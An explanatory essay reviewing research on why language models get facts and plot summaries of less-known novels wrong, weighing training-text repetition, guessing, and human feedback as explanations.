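The older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA also had a design flaw. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), the researcher Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, showed that a few simple rules could in theory pick the right option 79.6% of the time without the question. For example, if three of four options are rewordings of the claim that "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about drugs, the fourth is a good guess. A program based on these rules got about two thirds right. Evans and colleagues doubt that models had been relying on such tricks, because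 nearly all models score higher with two options than with the original five or six. This is weak evidence, since random guessing scores 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or six.

Few recent TruthfulQA scores are available. The leaderboard at LLM Stats, *TruthfulQA*, lists only 17 models. Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model from 2024, leads with 77.5%. The test is now little use for comparing the strongest models.

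### Counting the documents behind a fact

Most facts have no popular falsehood competing with them, so a model that gets Dante's birthplace wrong has probably not seen the right answer often enough. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how often a model must see a fact to learn it.

They first ran a program over several pretraining collections to identify the people, places and things named in each document. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each quiz question, they then counted the documents that named both the question's main subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

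A document can mention both Dante and his birthplace without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something related. Of ten documents counted for a fact, therefore, only about three may give the answer.

The researchers then had models trained on those collections answer the questions from memory. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. There is no obvious threshold at which a model has learned a fact, and each additional document helps less than the one before. The first ten-point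 gain takes about 90 more documents, and the last takes about 9,000.

Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered similar questions with the relevant text in front of them, and people did best on the ones about rare facts. The researchers also counted documents that mentioned only the subject or only the answer. These counts did not predict a model's accuracy for pairs that appeared together fewer than five times. By the same logic, a novelist's fame should do little to help a model recall the plot of a book of hers that nobody discusses.

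To test whether the relevant documents caused the higher accuracy, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model from scratch on the rest. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model had rarely answered them correctly. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training overall, which probably explains a little of the drop. The experiment is good evidence that repetition causes models to learn common facts, but it could not show much about rare ones.

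Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Extending the line to human accuracy gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion (10¹⁵), a thousand times fewer. Neither number should be taken literally, because the line was fitted to models whose sizes differ by a factor of only about 300.

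Collecting more text would probably not help much either, because facts that were rare in one of the five collections examined were generally rare in the others, even though the collections came from different sources. Accuracy did rise sharply, most of all for rare facts, when the prompt included a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. The models then answered questions about rare facts more accurately than questions about common ones, as people had.

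At about the same time, Mallen, Asai and colleagues studied the same question in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced the PopQA test. According to Kandpal and colleagues, Mallen's team used measures such as an entity's popularity on Wikipedia instead of counting documents. They too found that accuracy closely followed popularity and that looking up text helped with obscure subjects. Kalai and colleagues have since proved a related result about facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

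### Famous and obscure subjects

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models on 18,171 questions about subjects of varying popularity. The questions came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and from databases of films, books and academic work. For each kind of subject, the researchers ranked the entries by popularity, using views or votes where available and otherwise the number of recorded facts or works. They then split the ranking into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. In DBpedia, the most popular group (the head) contains 1.3% of the entries, the middle group (the torso) 15.8% and the least popular group (the tail) 82.9%.

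The prompt instructed the models to answer briefly and to reply "unsure" when they were not confident. The results below are for GPT-4, then the strongest model.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% |
| Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% |
| Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |
| All | 30.9% | 19.7% | 49.4% |

Accuracy halved from head to tail, mostly because GPT-4 tried to answer fewer of the questions (64% for the head and 35% for the tail). When it did answer, it was right 63% of the time for the head and 54% for the tail. Abstaining is reasonable when a model hasn't learned the answer. The overall accuracy of 31% also depends on the researchers' choice to ask the same number of questions about each group. Users presumably ask about famous subjects more often, but GPT-4 scored only 46% even on the most popular tenth of the head questions.

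Two weaker models, ChatGPT and Meta's base model LLaMA-33B, answered similar shares of the questions correctly, 20.3% and 18.2%. But ChatGPT answered 14.1% wrongly and LLaMA 80.0%, because ChatGPT usually abstained when it didn't have the right answer and LLaMA almost never did. Sun and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning explain such differences. The two models come from different companies and were trained on different text, so this comparison is suggestive at best. If the explanation is right, human labels made ChatGPT much more reliable without teaching it many more facts.

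These scores are from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, updated in October 2026, tests recall in fields such as law, health and business. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the remaining ones are hard. It does not break scores down by how well known a subject is, so the results can't show whether the gap between famous and obscure subjects has narrowed.

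### One wording is often not enough

A fact that appears in a thousand documents usually appears in many different wordings, so counting documents can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of variety. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, could separate the two because they invented the facts. They generated 100,000 fictional people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. In the basic version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. One begins, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

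They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models on questions about the other half, whose biographies had been in the training data but without any questions about them. In another version of the experiment, they included the questions and answers in pretraining from the start. A companion paper, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), gives the first two figures below.

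| Biographies | When the model saw questions and answers | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|---|
| One wording per person | After pretraining | 9.7% |
| Five wordings per person, sentences shuffled | After pretraining | 96.6% |
| One wording per person | During pretraining | 86.6% |

The models in the top row had memorised the biographies and could complete sentences from them, but could not answer simple questions about them. Using a larger model, pretraining for longer, or changing the settings for the later training on questions did not help.

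The reason seems to be where the network attaches the information. When a biography always has the same wording, the network can learn to predict "Princeton" from everything that precedes it, including Anya's birth date and the phrasing of the sentence, but a question supplies only her name. If the wording and order vary, her name is the only consistent clue, so the network has to connect Princeton to it. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by training simple classifiers to read a person's details from the network's internal state at the person's name. The classifiers nearly always succeeded with varied biographies, but with a single wording, much of the information was spread over the other words.

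Mixing the questions into pretraining had a similar effect, but the models learned in a less natural way. They first learned facts from the questions and answers, and then learned to connect the biographies to those facts. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. The same method reached 77.7% on more realistic biographies written by a language model.

If the only good source on an obscure novel is an encyclopedia article, a model might memorise the article and still fail to answer questions about the plot. Ratings would not have caused this failure, and example answers about other novels might not fix it. More varied text helped in the experiment, and a program could produce it by paraphrasing the article. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend this for rare but important information, and found that even shuffling sentences or translating them into French helped.

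Real models probably do better than the ones in the top row. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave varied biographies to only some of the people, whom they called celebrities, and accuracy improved considerably for everyone else too. A commercial model is trained on text about many celebrities, and about many novels that thousands of people have discussed. It may learn from these to attach a plot to a title, and then do the same for a novel with only one article. The experiment can't show how far this goes, since the models had at most 682 million parameters and were trained on little besides biographies. However, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of invented biographies, cites earlier evidence that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large models do.

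### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on the direction of the question as well as its wording. A model may correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse. A simple explanation is that the next-token loss on a sentence that names Oasis first trains the model to predict the Boardwalk from Oasis, but not Oasis from the Boardwalk.

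Models can also fail to recall facts for reasons other than rarity. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, collected facts that Llama 2 7B, a small chat model, got right with one prompt and wrong with another. The model could complete a sentence about Isaac Barrow's field of expertise (mathematics), but when asked for his professional field, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information provided. The researchers sorted about 200 such failures into wrong answers, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies. They found no significant link between the type of failure and the subject's popularity, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page.

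This counter-evidence is weaker than it may sound. It compares the kinds of mistakes the model made, not how often it made them, and covers only facts the model had recalled at least once. Jiang and colleagues did find somewhat more failures for less popular subjects, although the correlation was weak. Their result is compatible with Kandpal's curve, and suggests that once a model has learned a fact, popularity has less influence on what happens when recall fails.

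*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of current models. It checked whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and could recall them. A model counted as having stored a fact if, given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, it could complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To count as recalling the fact, it had to pass four questions without the article, two in each direction. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers from eight attempts were correct.

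By this standard, the strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without first working through the problem in writing, which the researchers call thinking. The difference between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points for storage but often more than 25 for recall. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main problem is now recalling knowledge rather than storing it.

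The definitions probably exaggerate the contrast. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any one question about a popular fact and an 80% chance for an obscure fact, whether the question tests storage or recall, and that the results are independent. It would pass at least one of the two storage tasks 99% of the time for popular facts and 96% for obscure ones, but all four recall questions only 66% and 41% of the time. The gap would be 3 points in storage and 25 in recall, even though the model found both kinds of question equally hard. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the real distortion should be smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

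The findings on reversed questions are less open to this objection. Models answered reversed questions less accurately than direct ones, but did equally well on both when choosing the answer from a list, so they had probably stored the connection. Thinking let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, with the largest gains on obscure facts and reversed questions.

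These results make Kandpal's projection look too pessimistic, at least for facts with a Wikipedia article. Developers probably give Wikipedia priority in pretraining, and Calderon and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. They also dropped any fact if a search turned up more than one possible answer. A minor character's fate in a novel with no article, and perhaps only a handful of reviews, is a much harder case, and models may still not have stored many such facts.

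## 2023 to 2026: plot summaries of famous and lesser-known fiction

Nelson's own examples are far better known than that. In his 2023 essay for The Conversation, he reports asking ChatGPT to summarise the plots of three works that all have Wikipedia articles. Its summary of *The Lord of the Rings* had only a few mistakes. Its summaries of *The Pirates of Penzance*, a comic opera by Gilbert and Sullivan, and *The Left Hand of Darkness*, a science fiction novel by Ursula K. Le Guin, came "close to playing Mad Libs with the character and place names". (In Mad Libs, a party game, players choose words to fill the blanks in a story they haven't seen.) Nelson concluded that the quality of the Wikipedia articles doesn't matter, because the model "needs feedback, not just content".

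He uses "feedback" to mean judgements from users, developers and contractors. ChatGPT also invited users who marked an answer as bad to write what a good one would contain. Such a correction is itself content, so feedback and content overlap. He chose fiction because he suspected the model had been trained more rigorously on non-fiction.

### What the test can show

The test is easy to repeat but hard to learn much from, partly because it covers three works, only one of them very famous. Nelson prints none of the summaries, so readers can't count the mistakes. He also doesn't say whether he asked more than once or which model he used. In 2023 ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 for most users and on GPT-4 for subscribers, and the two differed a lot in how much they could recall about novels.

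A bigger problem is that he compared works that differed in fame without knowing how much feedback each had received. He gives no evidence that raters had judged summaries of Tolkien or neglected those of Le Guin. The only raters he describes in any detail are Kenyan workers whom Time magazine had investigated. Hundreds of them spent thousands of hours labelling racist, sexist and violent text so that ChatGPT would not copy it. They earned at most $2 an hour, and many reported psychological distress. Their work shows the hidden labour behind a chatbot, but recognising abusive text is a different job from checking a plot summary for accuracy.

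The comparison with Mad Libs is still a useful clue. If ChatGPT was shuffling the right names, it had learned which characters and places belong to each work but not how they are connected. A model trained on too little text about a work might well make this kind of mistake, because names come up in almost any discussion of a novel, whereas a particular event may appear only in the longer accounts.

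### Three possible explanations

Nelson's results have at least three possible explanations, and they make different predictions about a base model, which nobody has rated.

| Explanation | Base model | After training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Raters gave more feedback on famous works | Summarises Tolkien about as badly as Le Guin | Improves on the works that raters covered |
| Famous plots appear more often in the training text | Already does better on Tolkien | Still does better on Tolkien |
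| The model guesses when it doesn't know a plot | Garbles lesser-known plots and rarely abstains | Abstains more often, if raters reward it for doing so |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A habit of guessing would explain why ChatGPT wrote a garbled summary of Le Guin's novel instead of saying that it didn't know the plot well. It wouldn't explain why the model got Tolkien's plot right, but repetition would. Only Nelson's explanation needs ratings to account for the difference between the works.

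GPT-3 answered questions about the plots of books and films with no training beyond pretraining, which is some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. A weaker version could still be true, in which pretraining supplies rough knowledge of many plots and raters then correct the model's mistakes about the famous ones.

### How much plot can a ranking carry?

Counting bits gives an upper limit on how much a model could have learned from raters' rankings. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A rater who ranks nine answers chooses one of 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 possible orders, which conveys at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Even if every ranking had covered nine answers, the total would have been about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, which is the size of roughly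 13,000 words of plain English text.

The real amount was smaller. Many rankings covered fewer answers, and a ranking of four conveys at most 4.6 bits, so the total would be at most 19 kilobytes if every ranking covered four. Raters also disagreed in more than a quarter of comparisons, so part of what they conveyed was noise.

*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) collected Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels, which averaged 990 tokens. At about 4.5 characters per token, each summary takes up around 4.5 kilobytes, so 76 kilobytes would hold 17 of them. If a good compression program shrank each one to a fifth of its size, about 85 would fit. Rankings on this scale can't have supplied all the plots a chatbot can summarise, even if raters had ranked nothing but plot summaries.

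The 610,000 bits from raters could still have helped the model choose between versions of a plot it had already learned. If pretraining left a model about equally likely to say that Tomas drowns or survives in *The Ferry at Orrin*, a single bit would be enough to settle the question, and 610,000 bits could settle a great many such questions. But raters would have had to judge plot summaries and know the plots. Summaries of any kind made up only about 4% of the ranked prompts from customers.

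The calculation is also less decisive for ChatGPT, which had many more users to collect ratings from. A thumbs up or down conveys at most one bit, so 100 million ratings would convey at most 12.5 megabytes, the size of about 2,800 uncompressed plot summaries. That amount is no longer negligible, although few users who ask for the plot of an opera can tell whether the answer is correct.

Demonstrations contain much more information than rankings because they are text. A rater can write out a whole plot in 990 tokens. InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations could have covered about 13,000 works if all of them had been plot summaries, but there is no sign that many were.

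Teaching a model a general habit takes far less information than teaching it the plots of many books. Admitting when it doesn't know a work is one rule that applies to every title, and a model might learn it from a few thousand consistent rankings. Ratings could therefore plausibly change whether a model guesses, but they are much less likely to be the source of what it knows about Tolkien.

### Which novels GPT-4 knew

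Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested what ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4 had learned of 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020. They took 100 passages from each book, each 40 to 60 tokens long and containing a single name, then blanked out the name and asked the model to supply it. In one example from their prompt, the door opens and someone "dressed and hatted" comes in with a cup of tea. Nothing in the passage indicates that the missing name is Gerty. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Always guessing "Mary" would be right 0.6% of the time. A model that does much better has presumably learned some of the book's text.

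| Book or group of books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 51% | 20% |
| Science fiction and fantasy (average) | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Bestsellers (average) | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees (average) | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Fiction in English from outside the US and UK (average) | 2.0% | 0.9% |

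GPT-4 scored higher on only 16 other books than on *The Fellowship of the Ring*, the first volume of *The Lord of the Rings*. ChatGPT did much worse on that volume, so it matters which version Nelson used. The low average for bestsellers is surprising, and evidently a model can retain little of a novel that sold well in its day.

The researchers then checked whether scores were higher for books with more text on the web. They picked ten short strings of words from each book and counted exact matches in Google, Bing and two large collections of training text. The rank correlation between matches and GPT-4's score was between 0.70 and 0.84 for books published before 1928, which are out of copyright in the US, and between 0.21 and 0.41 for later books. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Text from copyrighted novels often turned up on sites with study notes and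 reader reviews, such as LitCharts and Goodreads, so a novel that teachers assign may be better represented than one that people read only for pleasure.

Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both the number of copies on the web and the higher scores, and they don't claim that the copies caused the scores. Popularity also complicates the comparison with Nelson's explanation, since popular books presumably attract more questions from users and more ratings. But feedback is an unlikely cause, because raters would have had to tell the model who came through the door in passages that the researchers picked at random.

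The same team also ran their test on BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in missing words, without human ratings. It scored close to zero on every book in the table of top scores except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it got 13%. BERT's training text included a copy of that novel. One book in one old model is limited evidence, but in this case a model learned a novel from its text alone.

Recognising a passage is very different from summarising a plot. In a test closer to recalling ordinary facts, the team gave the models a 250-word passage and asked when the book was first published. GPT-4 was wrong by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it recognised best and 14.5 years for the tenth it recognised least. The corresponding average errors for ChatGPT were 3.3 and 29.8 years. Yet ChatGPT failed to give a date for only 9% of the books in the lowest tenth, and GPT-4 always gave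 one. Both models seem to have guessed freely about books they hardly recognised, as the third explanation predicts.

On the missing-name test, the models' wrong guesses for books outside the best-known and least-known tenths were about four times as likely to be names associated with the best-known books as names associated with the least-known. A model that lacks the details of a lesser-known plot may fill the gaps with material from famous ones.

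### Memorised books in models that nobody had rated

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for longer stretches of memorised text. They tested 14 models that continue a piece of text and left out chatbots trained further to follow instructions. The Meta models they tested, such as Llama 3.1 70B, are base models, so human ratings can't explain those models' results.

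The researchers chose 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half at random and the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated this until the end of the book. A passage counted as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a model to give each of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87% on average.

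Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on Books3, was the biggest exception. About 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* fell within passages it had memorised, compared with about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and below 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. When the researchers gave Llama the opening text of the Harry Potter novel, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it continue chapter by chapter, it reproduced nearly the whole book.

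As a check, they ran the same procedure on novels published after Meta had finished collecting its training data. They found only copyright notices and well-known quotations, so the high scores are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

All of these books were in Books3, but Llama memorised them to very different degrees. Cooper and colleagues had expected it to memorise more of popular books because other websites repeat parts of them. Passages from *Beloved* that several companies' models had memorised were famous quotations with many copies online. This fits the explanation well, although the experiment didn't vary the number of copies. Nelson therefore has a point when he says that good content isn't enough. Books3 contained all of *Sandman Slim*, but Llama retained almost none of its wording. But the Harry Potter novel's advantage was probably more text, since nobody had rated Llama's answers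 about either book.

These measurements concern exact wording, and a model can learn a plot without being able to recite the novel. The opposite happened in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, where models completed biographies they couldn't answer questions about. The share of *Beloved* that the researchers could extract from Llama also depended on the prompt. It rose from 12.5% to nearly 80% when they supplied 800 tokens at a time, so a low score doesn't mean that a model retained nothing from the book.

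### Questions about films and books

The Head-to-Tail test by Sun and colleagues includes about 6,000 questions on films and books. GPT-4's results follow, from the most popular group (the head) to the least popular (the tail).

| Group | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films: head | 59.3% | 14.8% | 25.9% |
| Films: torso | 55.0% | 16.9% | 28.1% |
| Films: tail | 10.9% | 14.7% | 74.4% |
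| Books: head | 22.8% | 24.4% | 52.8% |
| Books: torso | 24.3% | 21.8% | 53.9% |
| Books: tail | 16.9% | 12.0% | 71.1% |

When GPT-4 gave an answer about a film, it was right more often for the head (80%) than for the tail (43%), as one would expect. For books the difference between groups was much smaller, and its answers were right more often for the tail (58%) than for the head (48%). It isn't obvious why. Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, fell from 15.0% correct on books in the head to 3.1% in the tail, and gave wrong answers to more than half the book questions in every group.

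The questions ask for attributes such as a book's author, so they only indirectly measure how well a model knows plots. When asked who wrote *Choke*, a 1996 novel by Stuart Woods, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title.

The test also compares LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, which is the same model after further training on example conversations. Because the two share the same pretraining, this comparison shows the effect of further training on guessing more clearly than the one between ChatGPT and LLaMA. Across the whole test, the training reduced wrong answers from 84.3% to 62.6% by making the model abstain more often, not by giving it more knowledge. Abstentions rose from 1.3% to 28.2%, and correct answers fell from 14.4% to 9.2%.

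The wording of the request also affects accuracy. When the researchers removed the option of answering "unsure", ChatGPT's rate of wrong answers rose by 13 percentage points on a sample of 150 questions. A user who asks for the plot of *The Left Hand of Darkness* doesn't offer that option either, which may have made Nelson's summaries worse.

### Summaries from memory compared with summaries from the text

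Few researchers have tested plot summaries that models write from memory. In an early attempt, *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), Javier Coronado-Blázquez had several models summarise books without the text and compared the results with good human summaries. Each model judged its own summaries and those of the others, to show whether models favour their own style. He also used automatic scores for overlap in wording and meaning. He found that the models' summaries differed in both content and style. However, asking a model whether two summaries agree is a looser standard than checking each claim.

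Coronado-Blázquez then joined a larger team for a follow-up. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models summarize a book better from memory or after reading it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized 25 classics, including *Pride and Prejudice*, *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, writing five summaries of every book from memory and five with the full text in the prompt.

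The researchers paired each memory summary with each text summary, making 25 pairs per book, and had a model judge which summary in each pair was more complete. A pair scored 1 if it was the memory summary, −1 if it was the text summary, and 0 for a tie, so each book's total could range from −25 to 25. On average, the text summaries were judged more complete for both models, with either model as the judge, and many books scored below −20.

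Summaries written from memory sometimes beat those written with the full text. *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest book at close to half a million words, scored above 20 for some combinations of writer and judge, and *Ulysses* had positive scores for most. *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, and between −3 and −25 when GPT-4.1 did. The team read some of the summaries and found that Gemini sometimes left its summary unfinished when given the whole of *The Divine Comedy*. At least part of memory's advantage therefore came from these unfinished summaries rather than from especially good recall of Dante.

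These results are weak evidence about accuracy, because the judge was instructed only to choose the more complete summary. A summary written from memory could gain a point for an invented subplot. The judge saw the two summaries but not the book, and the one from memory always came first, which might have influenced its choice. Fu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to less well-known books. They included none, so the study can't test Nelson's comparison.

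### Nine models and 150 novels

Hicke and colleagues tested models on a wider range of books. Their 150 novels are all out of copyright in the US and all have a plot summary on Wikipedia. They range from *Frankenstein* and *Dracula* to books that few people read now, such as Alice Hegan Rice's *Sandy* and Mary E. Wilkins's *The Jamesons*. Nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarised each novel in response to four prompts, producing 5,400 summaries. Two of the prompts included the full text, and the other two gave only the title and author. One prompt of each kind also included Wikipedia's guidelines on writing plot summaries.

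To compare them, the researchers had another model, GPT-OSS 120b, read one chapter at a time and decide which sentences of a summary described something that happened in it. Some sentences matched no chapter. The researchers checked the model's decisions against those of two experts on four novels, and it scored 80 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken matches.

| Source of the summary | Sentences that matched no chapter | Chapters that matched no sentence |
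|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9% | 22% |
| Models with the full text | 5% | 27% |
| Models with the full text and guidelines | 7% | 27% |
| Models with title and author only | 23% | 42% |
| Models with title, author and guidelines | 24% | 42% |

A sentence may be true even if it matches no chapter, because human summaries often mention things that the novel doesn't state outright, such as the year in which it takes place. Matching sentences may also contain errors, since one correct event is enough for a match. The method is much cruder than claim-level accuracy, but it still shows a large difference between reading and remembering. The summaries from memory were shorter, skipped more of the book and were more likely to put events in the wrong order.

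Results also varied widely between the models included in the averages. Over all four prompts, 27% of the sentences by Qwen 3.5 (9b), a small open model, matched nothing, compared with 6% for GPT 5.4 and 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the four prompts withheld the text. If all of GPT 5.4's unmatched sentences came from those two prompts, they would make up about 12% of the sentences it wrote from memory. That is the highest the figure could be, and it is not far from Wikipedia's 9%.

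The researchers print all the models' summaries of one book, *Carmilla*, Sheridan Le Fanu's 1872 vampire story. In it, a young woman called Laura falls ill after her father takes in a mysterious guest, Carmilla. Carmilla is a vampire who, under the name Millarca, has already killed Bertha, the niece of a family friend, General Spielsdorf.

With only the title and author, Qwen 2.5 (7b) gave Laura an aunt called Countess Dolmancé, who isn't in the book. With the Wikipedia guidelines as well, it replaced Laura with a character called Lucy Hiller, who has a secret romance with her cousin. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, kept more of the right names but turned Bertha into Laura's governess and had her catch Carmilla drinking blood. That is close to the kind of error Nelson described. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an essentially correct account, including the axe the General uses to attack Carmilla. GPT 5.4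 also followed the plot, although one of its two versions had the General recognise Carmilla's portrait among some old paintings. In the Wikipedia summary, Laura finds the portrait.

Small and large models presumably all saw Wikipedia's article on *Carmilla*, and all nine had probably been through some training on human feedback. They differ most clearly in size and amount of pretraining, so the better summaries are evidence against Nelson. The evidence is weak because the companies behind the largest models probably also collected the most feedback.

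The strongest models don't seem to be reciting Wikipedia. Gemini 3.1 Pro's summaries scored 6.8 on a standard 0-to-100 measure of shared wording when compared with Wikipedia's summaries of the same novels. Two human summaries of different novels scored 1.2. The models could still have learned the plots from Wikipedia and reworded them.

Hicke and colleagues report averages over all 150 novels and don't compare famous books with obscure ones. They have released their data, so someone could check whether a novel's popularity is related to its number of unmatched sentences. That would be the closest thing yet to a large version of Nelson's test, though it would exclude novels without a Wikipedia plot summary.

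### Reading a page that the model has been given

Nelson also wrote that chatbots can't read an encyclopedia page and then make only statements consistent with it. The 150 novels give some evidence on this, using texts much longer than an encyclopedia page. When the models had the full text, their summaries had fewer unmatched sentences than Wikipedia's. OpenAI had to cut novels into passages for GPT-3, but these models took in whole books of up to 488,000 tokens.

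The models still made mistakes when given the complete text. Qwen 3.5 (9b) wrote that the General's dead niece in *Carmilla* was Millarca, who is the vampire that killed her. Confusing characters was also the most common error in OpenAI's experiment. A sentence like Qwen's could easily match the chapter in which the General tells his story, so the low share of unmatched sentences doesn't mean that the matched ones were all correct.

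Nearly all the models also concentrated on the ending more than the human writers did, and having the text made this worse. To find out why, the researchers examined which chapter Qwen 3.5 (9b) drew on most heavily as it wrote each sentence. For *Carmilla*, a short book, the sentence described that chapter in 86% to 95% of cases. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, it did so in only 25% to 33% of cases.

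Claude 4.5 Opus's score of 62.1% on the FACTS test with supplied documents, which applies a stricter standard, also leaves room for errors. Overall, the evidence suggests that Nelson's "can't" is too strong for current models, but that users shouldn't count on every statement in a summary being supported. It doesn't settle how much of this ability comes from human feedback, though OpenAI's early experiments suggest that demonstrations helped a good deal.

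Web search makes the two kinds of summary harder to tell apart. A chatbot that can search may answer a request for the plot of *The Pirates of Penzance* by fetching an article and summarising it. The result then depends on whether the search finds a good page and whether the model reports it correctly. A good summary would not show that the model had learned the plot, or that anyone had rated its answers about Gilbert and Sullivan. Anyone who repeats Nelson's test today has to turn search off to assess the model's memory.

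Search should help most with lesser-known works that have a good article, just as supplying Wikipedia paragraphs helped most with rare facts in Kandpal's study. For a novel that has only a publisher's blurb and two reader reviews, search may find nothing about how the story ends, and the model would still have to abstain or guess.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies tests a model on the same famous and obscure plots before and after training on human feedback. That test would need a model whose developers have published the training text, the base model and the version trained on feedback. Researchers could then count how many training documents discuss each work, as Kandpal's team did for trivia.

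They would choose pairs of works whose Wikipedia summaries are equally long, detailed and accurate, but where one work appears in 100 times as many documents as the other. This would test Nelson's claim that the article's quality doesn't matter, and show whether repetition does. If accuracy on plots rises ten points with each tenfold increase in documents, as in Kandpal's curve for trivia, the model should score about 20 points higher on the better-known work. A gap that large in the base model would be hard to attribute to human feedback.

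Both versions of the model would get only the title and author, with search turned off. A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so each prompt would start with a few sample summaries and one sample reply of "I don't know this work." People who had read the works would break the models' summaries into claims and check them against the works rather than an encyclopedia article. The researchers would report the share of claims that were correct, along with the number of claims and how often each version declined to give a summary.

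A few invented titles, such as *The Ferry at Orrin*, would help to measure guessing, because the only accurate response to a request for the plot is that the model doesn't know of such a novel. If the base model makes up a plot and the version trained on human ratings abstains, feedback has reduced guessing. But if the trained version also abstains on real but obscure works that the base model could partly summarise, feedback has made it too cautious.

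Even this would only compare models as their developers happened to train them. A direct test of "feedback, not just content" would randomly assign the lesser-known works to three groups. For the first group, raters who had read the works would compare the model's summaries, and researchers would train the model on the raters' choices. For the second, researchers would add varied descriptions of the plots to the training text, without ratings. The third group would get neither. If Nelson is right, accuracy should improve for the works with ratings and hardly change for those with only the extra text.

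## 2023 to 2024: teaching a model to say it does not know

John Schulman made a stronger argument for feedback than Nelson's in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. He argued that models should learn facts in pretraining, and that feedback has the narrower role of teaching them when to answer and when to abstain. UC Berkeley's announcement describes him as a co-founder of OpenAI who led a team there working on ChatGPT and RLHF. The talk gave the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg a reason for using reinforcement learning, which had puzzled him because imitation is so much easier. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) sets out the argument in more detail.

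### How correct demonstrations can teach a model to invent

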